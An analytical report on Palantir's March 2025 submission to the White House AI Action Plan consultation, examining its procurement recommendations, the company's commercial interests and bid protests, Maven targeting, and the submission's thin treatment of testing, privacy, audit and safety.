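# Palantir's March 2025 Submission on the US AI Action Plan

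## What the White House asked for and what Palantir sent

On 15 March 2025 Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data and AI software to governments and businesses, sent the White House 13 pages of advice on artificial intelligence. The Trump administration was drafting a national AI Action Plan and had invited the public to suggest what it should include. Most of Palantir's 14 recommendations deal with how federal agencies buy AI software, approve it for use, pay for it and deploy it. The White House published its finished plan on 23 July 2025.

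### The consultation

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three White House officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI on 20 January. He told the same three officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that hindered the new policy.

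Two weeks later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information (RFI), a formal, non-binding call for public comment. It appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), because NITRD, a research coordination office under the foundation, collected the replies. Anyone could send one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. Respondents had to give their name and attach a statement allowing the government to reuse their text in the plan without attribution, but they did not have to disclose contracts or any other interest.

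OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and suggested about twenty topics, from chips and data centres to procurement and export controls. The topics included risks, explainability and safety standards, but the wording of the request favoured deregulation. The plan's stated purpose was to extend American dominance and to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, and OSTP blamed Biden's order for imposing such requirements. Respondents could still ask for more safety rules, but they had to argue against a premise that companies complaining about regulation could take as given.

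Palantir accepted the premise but applied it mostly to the government's own red tape, the "byzantine procurement and certification processes" that an agency goes through before it can use a piece of software. None of the fourteen recommendations would lift a regulation on private AI developers, and one, on chip exports, calls for stricter rules.

OSTP published the replies in April. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* gives the official count as 10,068, after the office removed duplicates and irrelevant messages. The comment period ran from 6 February to 15 March, a little over five weeks, though the White House press release gives it as seven. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and the administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" the next day. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three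 pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

### What Palantir sells

Palantir started in 2003 with software that US intelligence agencies used to track terrorists. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company's annual report to investors, lists four main products. Gotham combines data from many sensors and sources for military and intelligence users. Foundry combines data for companies and civilian agencies. Apollo delivers updates to the other products wherever a customer runs them, and AIP connects language models to the customer's data and operations. Other suppliers provide the language models, which may help explain why Palantir limited its advice to the "software and application portions of AI policy" and left energy and the workforce to others.

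Government customers provided 54% of Palantir's $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that in the third quarter of 2026 sales to American companies ($984 million) passed sales to the US government ($953 million) for the first time, although government sales had nearly doubled in a year.

Palantir makes two statements in its annual report that bear directly on the submission: it intends to win a larger share of federal spending on software, and it regards its basic competitor as "the internal software development efforts of our potential customers". Its main rival for federal work is therefore an agency that decides to build its own system, and Palantir benefits greatly from a law that pushes agencies to buy instead. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA) directs agencies to buy commercial products where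 practicable, and to adjust their requirements so that commercial products can meet them. "Commercial" covers anything of a kind that companies sell or offer to the public, including versions that the vendor modifies for the government. Palantir lists the effect of FASA among the expectations behind its growth forecasts.

### Where the procurement ideas came from

Palantir had been making this case for months. On 31 October 2024 its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, published "The Defense Reformation", eighteen theses on how the Pentagon buys things, consciously imitating Martin Luther. On 28 January 2025, five days after Trump's order, Sankar (2025) made the argument in his *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee* and attached the whole treatise.

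Sankar argues that the Pentagon is the only buyer in its market, a monopsony, and has made its suppliers resemble it. By his figures, specialist defence firms received 6% of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell, and the rest went to companies like Chrysler, which made cars as well as missiles. The specialists now receive 86%. In several theses he blames particular buying habits. In Thesis 2 he criticises cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a supplier's costs and adds a fee. He allows that they may suit an aircraft carrier, but thinks that for 95% of purchases they remove any reward for being fast or cheap. In Thesis 13 he calls FASA's preference for commercial products "the most violated law in the land", because officials keep recreating things that industry already makes.

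Both complaints reappear in the March submission. Its first recommendation is for stronger enforcement of FASA, and a later one is for firm fixed prices, the opposite of cost-plus. Sankar had also praised the FoRGED Act, a bill from the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, that would make commercial products the Pentagon's default purchase. Palantir (2025) calls the same bill an "excellent starting point".

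When Sankar explained the treatise in Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change*, a December 2024 interview, his first message was that government needs more internal competition, with rival programmes pursuing the same goal. The treatise also proposes giving regional military commands their own money to spend. Neither proposal is in the submission. Palantir kept the part about buying from commercial vendors, which is closest to its own sales, and extended it from the Pentagon to the whole federal government.

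### The fourteen recommendations

The list uses three more terms. An authority to operate (ATO) is the security approval a system needs before a federal agency may run it. Other transaction authority (OTA) is a legal power to sign agreements outside most of the standard federal contracting rules, meant mainly to attract firms that do not usually sell to the government. A commercial solutions opening (CSO) is a simplified way to invite and select innovative commercial offers. Agencies often use the two together, choosing a supplier through a CSO and signing the agreement under an OTA. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had recently told the Pentagon to use both by default when buying software, and Palantir wanted other agencies to consider doing the same.

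Testing and evaluation (T&E) means checking that a system performs as it should, before release and during use. A testbed is a controlled environment where developers can build or try AI systems on realistic data. Command and control (C2) refers to the systems commanders use to see a situation, make decisions and give orders.

Palantir arranged its recommendations under five headings: buying and deploying AI (three items), data infrastructure (two), incentives for adoption (two), opportunities already open to government (four) and global leadership (three). The last column of the table shows whom each item would affect.

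| Item | Recommendation | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Strengthen FASA and review current projects for compliance | All agencies |
| 1b | Speed up ATOs for AI systems | All agencies |
| 1c | Use OTAs more often for AI, on commercial terms | All agencies |
| 2a | Build T&E teams, guidelines and environments | All agencies |
| 2b | Give priority to privacy, security and data governance | All agencies |
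| 3a | Create testbeds that use each agency's own data | All agencies |
| 3b | Aim to spend 1% of every agency's budget on AI | All agencies |
| 4a | Fund more AI in C2 systems | Military |
| 4b | Invest in healthcare data | Health |
| 4c | Use AI to detect fraud and corruption | All agencies |
| 4d | Require a flagship AI project from each agency within nine months | All agencies |
| 5a | Host the next global AI summit in Silicon Valley in 2025 | Foreign policy |
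| 5b | Enforce and update export controls on advanced chips | Trade and security |
| 5c | Develop AI with allies in line with American values | Foreign policy |

Nine of the fourteen items in the table apply to every agency, including civilian ones, and only the C2 item is purely military. McKay's summary for the AI news site Maginative, *Palantir Urges U.S. to Prioritize National Security and AI Adoption*, can make the submission seem to be mainly about defence. It puts national security "at the core" of the recommendations and lists military applications first among the things that set Palantir apart from Google and OpenAI.

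The impression does have a basis in Palantir's prose. The section on FASA would apply to any department, yet nearly all its examples come from the Pentagon, and it speaks of AI that is "ready to be deployed in the fight today". China appears on the first page. Export controls and alliances are also security policy in a broad sense. But a reader who files the document under defence will miss its largest demands, such as the 1% budget goal. (It is a goal. McKay reports it as a mandate, a word that Palantir uses only for the flagship projects.)

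### Palantir's own stake

Palantir cites two successes to show that AI already works in government. One is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for putting AI into military intelligence and targeting, which supports the request for more C2 funding. The other is the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a national collection of patient records for research, which supports the request for healthcare data. Palantir supplies software to both but doesn't say so anywhere in the 13 pages. The opening letter mentions that defence and intelligence agencies and healthcare companies rely on Palantir's software, but it doesn't connect this to either example.

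Palantir's role in Maven was public. In the Defense One interview, Sankar had discussed the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software, as part of Palantir's own government business. Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data vendor, puts the ceiling of the company's Maven contract at $480 million in 2024 and about $1.3 billion in 2025. OSTP officials could therefore probably have filled in that gap themselves.

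Research papers confirm Palantir's lesser-known connection to N3C. *The N3C governance ecosystem* (Suver, Harper and colleagues, 2023) lists Palantir among the project's "technology and commercial partners". In *Insights from an N3C RECOVER EHR-based cohort study* (2024), researchers studying COVID reinfection report that they accessed and analysed the records through Palantir's Foundry, inside a data enclave that the National Institutes of Health manages.

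N3C looks like a success. Suver and colleagues, who took part in the project and so are not neutral, report records from more than 20 million people by September 2023, and over 500 research projects. They credit much of this to how the partners governed the data. Researchers needed approval for each project and could not download individual records. N3C is therefore decent evidence for careful data sharing, but weaker evidence for any one supplier's product.

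Palantir had a commercial interest in other items too. The submission names four data protection measures that agencies should adopt: access controls, deletion, minimisation (collecting and keeping only necessary data) and lineage tracking (recording where data came from). All four correspond to features that Palantir advertises in its annual report. Palantir has also benefited from CSOs, receiving 40% of the Defense Department's unclassified CSO spending in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That was only $27 million, so Palantir stood to gain mainly from growth in CSO spending.

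OSTP had not asked for disclosure, and Palantir broke no rule by leaving it out. Palantir had told Congress more in September 2024, when Sankar (2024) stated in a disclosure to a House committee that the company had "numerous contracts and subcontracts" serving the Defense Department, and attached a list with the amounts. A similar statement would have fit in the submission, which was two pages under the limit.

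Palantir also had ways to reach the government besides the RFI. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), a watchdog investigation from the month before the submission, traced a sharp rise in the company's lobbying and a run of hires from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. Trump also made Gregory Barbaccia, once Palantir's head of intelligence and investigations, the federal chief information officer. According to Legis1, Palantir spent $1.64 million on in-house lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and, after a dip that summer, $2.08 million in the second quarter of 2026.

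Companies normally argue for their own interests in consultations like this one, and OSTP had expressly invited the private sector to take part. A proposal that would make Palantir money can still be a good one. Agencies sometimes spend years building software they could have bought, and some of the recommendations would help Palantir's competitors or burden Palantir. For example, fixed prices make the supplier pay for overruns, and skilled government testers would examine Palantir's products along with everyone else's. Palantir's financial interest matters most where it offers its own word as the evidence, as when it asserts Maven's "success" in a single sentence without a figure or a source.

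## Recommendations on buying, approving and funding AI

### Commercial products first

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act already requires agencies to prefer commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Palantir's first recommendation is a stricter rule that agencies put modifiable commercial products ahead of custom development "absent rare and justifiable circumstances". Palantir also wants the government to review every planned and current project for compliance and to consider reopening bidding on those that fail, especially those at an early stage.

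Palantir's successful lawsuit against the Army is the clearest guide to what the law requires today. The Army wanted to modernise its Distributed Common Ground System, which processes and distributes battlefield intelligence. It had spent 15 years and $6 billion on the system by 2016, according to Defense Daily's *Landmark Ruling Gives Palantir Second Shot at Providing Army's Data Management System*.

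The Federal Circuit's appeal ruling, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), recounts the events. In 2014, an Army-commissioned study recommended building on two commercial products, a cloud service and a data platform. A second analysis in July 2015 also favoured a mix of commercial and custom software. Palantir repeatedly told the Army that it already sold such a platform, and proposed a fixed price. Also in July 2015, the Army's market research report concluded in a few unsupported lines that the system "cannot be procured as a commercial product". The Army then sought a single contractor to develop it, whose costs the government would reimburse.

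Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears challenges to contract decisions, and lost. It then sued, and the Court of Federal Claims barred the Army from awarding the contract. The Federal Circuit agreed. Before inviting bids, an agency has to use its market research to determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs as sold, with modifications, or if the agency made reasonable changes to its requirements. The Army had skipped that step, and issued a formal determination only on 1 July 2016, the day after Palantir sued.

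The court did not order the Army to buy from Palantir. An agency that properly researches the market and finds nothing suitable can still build its own system. It doesn't have to write that determination down, as long as the record lets a judge follow the reasoning. The definition of "modifiable" that the court cited is also limited to changes customary in the commercial market and minor changes made for the government, provided the minor changes don't significantly alter what the product does outside government. The Army changed its strategy anyway, and Palantir won the work, as Washington Technology's *Palantir invokes its favorite law again* (2026) recounts.

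The FoRGED Act (the U.S. Senate's *Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense Act*) would add the paperwork that the court found missing from the law. Palantir doesn't mention that the bill would also let a contracting officer override its commercial default by declaring a product non-commercial in a written memo, with market research attached and a signed statement that the requirement could not reasonably change. The vendor would get a copy, which could help it in a protest. Defense Daily's *Wicker Bill Has Provisions Favoring Non-Traditional Defense Companies* names Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX among the likely winners, at the expense of Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other established contractors.

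### Three disputes with one agency

The proposed review of running projects would reach systems like MARS, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has been developing for eight years to replace a Cold War system. Palantir protested in 2026 that the agency was wasting money by building from scratch and refusing to consider a commercial product, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A DIA spokesperson replied that MARS "used predominantly commercial off the shelf software" within a modular design. If that is right, the dispute is less about buying versus building than about who puts the parts together. FASA doesn't clearly settle whether that should be the agency and its contractors or one vendor that sells a finished platform.

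The protest was probably the one that GAO dismissed on 3 June. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (47QFCA26R0023)* (2026) lists a Palantir protest against the Federal Acquisition Service, part of the General Services Administration, but doesn't name the programme. The timing fits, and a White House official had told Axios that the General Services Administration was one of the bodies that could cancel MARS. It isn't clear who won, because GAO's entry gives no reason for the dismissal. OrangeSlices' *Protest Dismissed* (2026), from a site that tracks federal contracts, notes that dismissals often follow an agency's own steps to fix the problem.

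Palantir got clearer results against two other DIA projects. In July 2025 it objected to the agency's plan to give more work on Prometheus, an intelligence analysis tool, to the firm already developing it. DIA took corrective action and GAO dismissed the case, but a year later Washington Technology could find no replacement solicitation. On 20 July 2026 Palantir protested against ASTRA, another custom analysis platform. *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) reports that DIA withdrew that solicitation four days later to review its strategy.

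Neither case produced a ruling that DIA had broken the law, so a vendor can evidently stop a project without one. Prometheus suggests that halting a custom project doesn't give analysts anything better to use. A government-wide review would lead to more such pauses, though concentrating on early projects, as Palantir suggests, would limit the damage. The submission doesn't say who would conduct the review, when it would be due, or how reviewers should treat money already spent on a half-built system.

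### Security approval

Palantir proposes four changes to the way agencies grant ATOs:

- guidelines for assessing the security of AI systems, so that vendors know in advance what reviewers will look for
- automated tools for some of the security tests
- a risk-based approach, with more scrutiny for (say) a targeting system than for one that sorts public comments
- "reciprocity", meaning that one agency accepts an approval that another has granted

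Reciprocity probably has the most commercial value, because a vendor approved by one department could use that approval in others instead of starting again. The saving would matter most to small companies, which have fewer sales to spread the cost over, but Palantir already sells to many agencies and so would have more approvals to reuse.

A second agency that relies on the first one's approval could inherit its mistake or run the software in a setup that nobody examined. Palantir writes a page later that AI models need "exact configurations to domain-specific contexts", which is hard to reconcile with a portable approval. A sensible version would let the second agency reuse the evidence on the common software, then check its own data, connections and user permissions. The submission doesn't go into this detail. It also gives no figure for how long approvals take or how many AI projects they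 hold up, so readers can't judge the size of the problem from it.

### Other transactions on commercial terms

Palantir's model for contracting was a memo that was nine days old at the time of the submission, Hegseth's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 6 March 2025). The memo set the CSO and OTA default and forbade defence offices to add restrictions beyond what statute requires. Stone reported for Reuters that a defence official told reporters the aim was to let non-traditional firms "play in the game" with the big contractors.

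Palantir's summary leaves out the memo's limits. The memo covers only programmes that are on the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway (a set of procedures for software development), are still in planning, and meet the legal conditions for a CSO or OTA. Palantir's proposed FASA review would also cover projects already under way.

OTAs were already common when Palantir made its submission. The Pentagon's spending commitments under them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO figures cited by Inside Unmanned Systems. GAO also found that the department doesn't systematically track how many prototypes go on to production contracts, so it's hard to tell whether the faster route delivers working systems sooner.

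Palantir complains that officials add ordinary contract terms to other transaction agreements (OTAs) until they resemble the contracts that OTAs were supposed to avoid. It suggests mandating firm fixed prices and standard commercial intellectual property terms. Fixed prices work best when both sides know what is being bought. With an experimental AI system, a careful supplier will raise its price to cover unexpected costs, and a careless one may do worse work when the money runs short.

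The property terms should concern a government that expects to use a system for decades. Under a typical commercial licence, the vendor keeps the code and the customer pays to use it. That spares the government the cost of owning software it may not need, and companies are more willing to sell if they keep their main asset. But it can also leave an agency unable to change vendors. Washington Technology's *Palantir challenges DIA's sole-source contract plan* (2025) reports that DIA said it could not hold a competition for Prometheus because it lacked the software rights and documentation to share with other bidders. Palantir objected to the sole-source plan, but its own proposal could produce more cases like it unless agencies also secure the right to export their data and connect rival products.

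### One per cent of what?

Palantir defends its 1% goal by arguing that agencies lack dedicated money for AI and are also held back by "bureaucratic drift". The money would go to "AI modernization", but the submission defines neither that phrase nor "budget". It also gives no target date or estimate of current spending, and does not specify whether the money would be new or come out of existing work.

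For the Defense Department, the sum a percentage represents depends heavily on the base. Congress authorised over $900 billion for defence and national security in fiscal 2026, including $161.7 billion for procurement, according to iQuasar's *FY2026 NDAA Signed into Law*, a note for government contractors. (An authorisation permits spending; Congress provides the money separately.) One per cent of the total is over $9 billion, compared with about $1.6 billion for one per cent of procurement.

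The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a companion battle management platform, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The larger target is about four times that request. The Pentagon could meet the smaller target with these two existing programmes, because the request for them already exceeds it.

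The problem is worse for agencies that mostly pay benefits, such as the Social Security Administration. If such an agency had a budget of $100 billion and the law required it to pay out $99 billion of that, 1 per cent of the total would be $1 billion, its entire budget for staff, offices and computers. One per cent of those running costs would be $10 million. Palantir cannot have meant 1 per cent of the total, but that is the literal meaning of "every agency budget".

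"AI modernization" is just as vague. An agency might count new cloud storage, the cleaning of old databases, or the full price of an office suite that includes a chatbot. A spending target also makes the more expensive version of a project look better, which is odd in a proposal that promises savings. Protecting money for AI has some merit, because data preparation and training tend to lose out to more urgent needs. But that argument works for any percentage, and the submission doesn't explain why it should be one percent.

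The flagship projects have a deadline of nine months after the plan's publication, and OSTP would approve them and see them through. If the July plan had included this deadline, it would have fallen on 23 April 2026. Palantir hoped the mandate would push officials to think creatively about their missions, and a short deadline discourages ten-year programmes.

Nine months is very little time to choose a problem, get OSTP's consent, buy the software, obtain an ATO and put the system to use. GAO had 100 days to rule on ASTRA, so a single bid protest could take up more than a third of the nine months. Agencies would tend to choose products they could install quickly from suppliers they already knew. They might also relabel something nearly finished, since the submission doesn't define "flagship" or "complete" and makes no allowance for an agency's size.

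### Fraud detection and health data

Palantir gives examples of fraud that suit pattern-finding software: inflated bills and rigged bids at the Pentagon, and the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses at the expense of Medicare and Medicaid. It wants agencies to standardise the anti-waste work of GAO and Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and to monitor for wrongdoing in real time. Taxpayers would gain if the software found fraud that auditors miss. But flagged cases still need investigating, and investigating false ones costs money and can delay legitimate payments. Palantir calls the approach "cost-effective" without estimating these costs or delays.

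The health recommendation is even less specific. Palantir asks for better upkeep of healthcare datasets and more projects like N3C "where prudent", but doesn't specify a budget, a lead agency or which data it has in mind. Researchers would benefit, as they did from N3C, but so would companies that sell platforms for hosting such data. Whether patients benefit depends largely on privacy rules.

### Command and control

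In the C2 item, Palantir asks for more money to put AI into the military's command systems and for "clear pathways" from experiment to regular use. It bases both requests on Maven.

The Maven Smart System gathers drone video, satellite images, signals intelligence and other data on one map. According to CSIS, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. AI models label possible targets, and people check the labels. A user can then select a target, see which weapons are in range, compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. One official said this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

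There is better evidence for Maven's speed than Palantir offered. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. CSIS also credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. These figures measure pace and staffing, but not how often the software, or the people checking it, picked the wrong target.

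On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Congress still has to approve the money each year, but the status suggests a long commitment and is close to the pathway into production that Palantir had wanted. The order doesn't show that Palantir brought this about, because the Pentagon had been expanding Maven for years.

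More money may not fix the broader problems with command and control (C2). CSIS notes that in April 2025 GAO found the Pentagon lacked a framework for its effort to connect command systems across the services, had not set concrete goals for it, and was duplicating work. Funding another layer of AI before fixing these problems risks paying for the same thing several times.

### Competition

An agency can follow a preference for commercial products while avoiding competition rules, because the preference concerns what it buys and the rules concern how it picks the seller. FASA requires that commercial vendors have the chance to compete. Palantir never asks for a waiver in its submission, and it invoked the Competition in Contracting Act when it challenged the plan for Prometheus.

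Wicker (2025), in *Wicker Outlines Pentagon Reform Plan*, argues that buying commercially adds competition and lowers costs, because government-specific rules keep smaller firms out. That is plausible for a first purchase. Palantir's 40% share of unclassified CSO spending in fiscal 2025 is weak evidence against it, because the total was only about $68 million and Bloomberg Government attributes $19.6 million of Palantir's $27 million to a single award. Excluding that award, Palantir's share of the remaining spending would have been about 15%.

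Awards after the first purchase are more troubling. Palantir built GARNET, a prototype platform for intelligence analysts, under an OTA. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then gave Palantir the production contract without a new competition, and the defence company BAE Systems protested. The agency cited a different law, which allows such awards if the original OTA was competitive, and kept the award in place. Washington Technology's *New defense law helps NGA fend off contract protest* (2025) reports that the agency also agreed to review the contract's scope and length to encourage later competition. Rivals may therefore get only one real chance to compete, at the prototype stage, when the contract's eventual size is hardest to judge.

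Feinberg went further on 4 August 2026 in a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He directed officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services through March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). He credited Palantir with helping the department understand delays in producing munitions, but named no product or contract. An official said such memos were standard practice across many companies and declined to give another example.

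Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) describes the memo as an award without competition. Strictly, the memo instructs officials to find money, some of which could flow through contracts that Palantir had already won competitively. But it names the supplier first and leaves officials to work out the purchase afterwards, the reverse of the market research that the Federal Circuit required of the Army. Defense One also reports that roughly half of the $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments to Palantir since 2024 came without competition.

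The need for speed can justify skipping some competitions. The Army's intelligence system took 15 years and $6 billion, and soldiers gain nothing from a year-long contest to replace software that already works. Federal rules allow an agency to skip competition if it documents urgency, critical follow-on work or the lack of another supplier, but Feinberg's memo cites none of these grounds.

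## How the submission treats safety and oversight

Palantir's 13-page submission never uses the word "safety". It uses "safe" once, where Palantir predicts that more AI in command systems will "keep Americans safe". The safeguards Palantir proposes mostly concern whether a system performs reliably, whether its data is secure, and whether agencies collect and keep more personal information than they need. A system could do well on all of these and still do harm, for example by working as intended for a bad purpose.

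### Testing before and after release

Palantir wants agencies to build their own capacity to test and evaluate models before and after release. Testing before release can catch a model that did well in the vendor's demonstration but fails on the agency's own material, though it only covers conditions the testers thought to include. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A tester who used only clear images would have missed that drop, and reporting only an overall average would have hidden it. These figures are old, and the models have probably improved since.

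Monitoring can catch problems that develop later, such as a change in billing codes or an enemy's new camouflage. It depends on somebody later learning the right answer, which may never happen if a person wrongly loses a benefit and doesn't complain. Some harm will also have occurred by the time anyone notices.

Palantir says AI projects often stall because agencies have no clear rules for certifying a system for use. It proposes a minimum standard for a first version, which the supplier would then improve until it meets the full requirements. This suits a document search tool, where early users will find faults that testers missed, much better than a targeting system, where a later update can't undo a strike. Palantir doesn't suggest where to set the minimum, how long a supplier would have to meet the full requirements, or when an agency should withdraw a system that never meets them.

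The testers would be small teams of government employees who know current methods and can deal with vendors as equals. This is one of the better ideas in the submission, because an agency without its own experts has to take the vendor's word. Palantir calls the cost "relatively minor". It describes the teams' job as giving agencies the confidence to "get AI into production", but doesn't say whether they could block a release or who they would report to.

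The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook from the month before the submission, already took a broader view of testing. It calls for testers to examine how people and machines work together, emergent behaviour (conduct that designers didn't plan) and "calibrated trust", which means that users rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants. An accurate model can fail on calibrated trust if its operators accept all its outputs, including the mistakes.

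### Data protection, human review and audit

Palantir calls privacy a national security issue as well as an individual right, because foreign adversaries could exploit leaked records. It also wants data rules that "check potential federal overreach". This is one of the few places where the submission treats the government as a possible source of harm. It proposes four data protection measures and says good data governance would make human intervention and later audits easier.

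| Safeguard | What it could catch or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | People opening records without permission | Misuse by people who have permission |
| Deletion | Leaks or new uses of old records | Copies elsewhere, and whatever a model learned from the records |
| Data minimisation | Collection of details the task doesn't need | Harm from details it does need |
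| Data lineage | Where an error came from and which results depend on it | A false entry that nobody checks against reality |
| Human intervention | Results that look wrong to the reviewer | Plausible errors, especially under time pressure |
| Later audit | Patterns of error or abuse | Anything the system didn't record |

The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may be an example of the lineage problem. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that more than 170 people died, mostly students, and that US officials told the New York Times an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that a US database still listed the building as military years after it had become a school, and that Maven took over the entry without verification. If those reports are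 right, a lineage record could have shown which database the entry came from and perhaps how old it was. Somebody would still have had to act on that information, for instance under a rule that old entries must be rechecked before a strike, which Palantir does not propose.

A more basic problem is that nobody can audit AI's role in a decision without a record that AI was used. The US military told reporters that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Palantir's request for "retrospective audit analyses" would help here if agencies took it seriously, but it doesn't specify who would do the audits or see the results.

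### From a testbed to a fraud detector

The submission proposes a testbed in which each agency would let companies and researchers work with some of its operational data and descriptions of the problems it wants to solve. The data would be "deidentified or minimized", and the agency's privacy officers would approve the method and set standards for who could use the data and for what. Palantir contrasts this with data.gov, the government's open data site, which leaves out sensitive records and gives users no good way to send feedback to the agency.

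One of Palantir's examples is catching fraud at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two big public health insurance programmes. To find false bills, CMS could copy past claims into the testbed, remove names and Social Security numbers, and give each patient a random code so that their claims stayed together. A company would train a model on claims that investigators had already judged honest or fraudulent, and government testers would try it on claims it hadn't seen. If it passed, CMS would run it on new claims, with names attached, and send the suspicious ones to investigators.

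Removing names doesn't make the patients anonymous. If the testbed covered a million patients and 1,000 of them lived in one small county, about a dozen of those might share a birth year. Half of that dozen might be the same sex, and perhaps only one of them went to hospital in a particular week. A neighbour with access to the data who remembered the hospital visit could find the record and read the rest of the patient's medical history.

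CMS could make the data less specific by giving only the state and the month, but then a doctor who billed for patients in two distant cities on the same afternoon would no longer stand out. The privacy officer has to choose between privacy and usefulness, and Palantir offers no standard for choosing. Keeping the claims inside the testbed reduces the risk, but the trained model has to leave the testbed, and attackers can sometimes extract personal information from a model. Palantir's 2023 *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy Request for Information* called for defences against attacks on the privacy of people whose data had trained a model, but the 2025 submission doesn't repeat the point.

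The next step is testing. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and the model catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85% of the claims it flagged would be honest, even though it would classify about 95% of all claims correctly. A competent test team would notice this before release.

Bias would be harder to find. If investigators had mostly looked at clinics in poor areas, the model would learn to flag clinics there too, and it would appear accurate on the test claims because the same investigators had judged them. To catch this, testers would have to compare errors across groups of clinics and patients, and ideally investigate a random sample of claims from scratch. Palantir asks for neither. It also doesn't mention what a wrongly flagged clinic or patient could do about it, although it wants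 agencies to deal with possible wrongdoing "in real time", which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

### What Palantir left out

The submission contains nothing on:

- catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon
- loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it
- evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for dangerous abilities
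- incident reporting
- bias and discrimination
- autonomous weapons, or who approves a strike

The chip export recommendation comes closest to the first of these, since it would slow down hostile governments. But it is about which countries get advanced AI, and doesn't cover what anyone could do with a model that is already available.

Palantir also proposes no independent body to enforce its safeguards. The testers and privacy officers would work for the same agency that wanted the system. Congress, the courts and GAO would remain, but none would be specifically responsible for checking whether an agency had tested a model properly or de-identified a dataset adequately.

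Palantir had covered several of these subjects in its 2023 response to OSTP. It recommended documenting every model's training, purpose and known limits, and said AI systems should allow for third-party oversight as well as internal audits. It wanted developers to compare outcomes by race, gender and age. It also explained that a system can't satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so an AI programme should choose its measures openly and document the consequences. It wrote that promoting innovation "should be contingent on preventing damaging outcomes or uses".

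In that response, Palantir preferred rules for each industry to one overarching law and did not push for strict regulation. It also made the same case for commercial software and data platforms that it would make in 2025. It said little about extreme risks beyond a line about accidents and "unintended harmful behavior".

Palantir (2023), a reply to a defence request for advice on using AI responsibly, went further on military AI than the 2025 submission. Its first principle was that some problems shouldn't be solved with AI. Palantir advised keeping humans in the loop wherever possible and treating any decision to remove them "with the utmost gravity". It also suggested having teams corrupt data or simulate attacks to see how a model failed, and using software that made users acknowledge the limits of AI analysis before opening certain tools. Both suggestions would have fitted easily into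 the 2025 recommendation on command systems.

Palantir's chief executive had already made several of these requests to senators in December 2023. Karp (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, asked for 1% of the Pentagon's budget to go to AI, for an obligation to buy commercial AI software, and for a reaffirmation of human oversight in defence. The 2025 submission extends the budget request to every agency and puts the preference for commercial software first. It reduces human oversight to a mention of "appropriate human interventions" in the section on data.

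OSTP's questions and Palantir's chosen scope explain much of what the submission omits on safety. In 2023 OSTP asked specifically about rights, safety and discrimination, while its 2025 request leaned towards deregulation. Palantir had also limited its submission to software and applications, so it could reasonably leave frontier evaluations and loss of control to the laboratories that supply its language models. But bias in a fraud detector and approval of a strike are application questions, and Palantir was recommending AI for both fraud detection and command systems. OSTP's 2025 request also listed risks and safety standards among its suggested topics.

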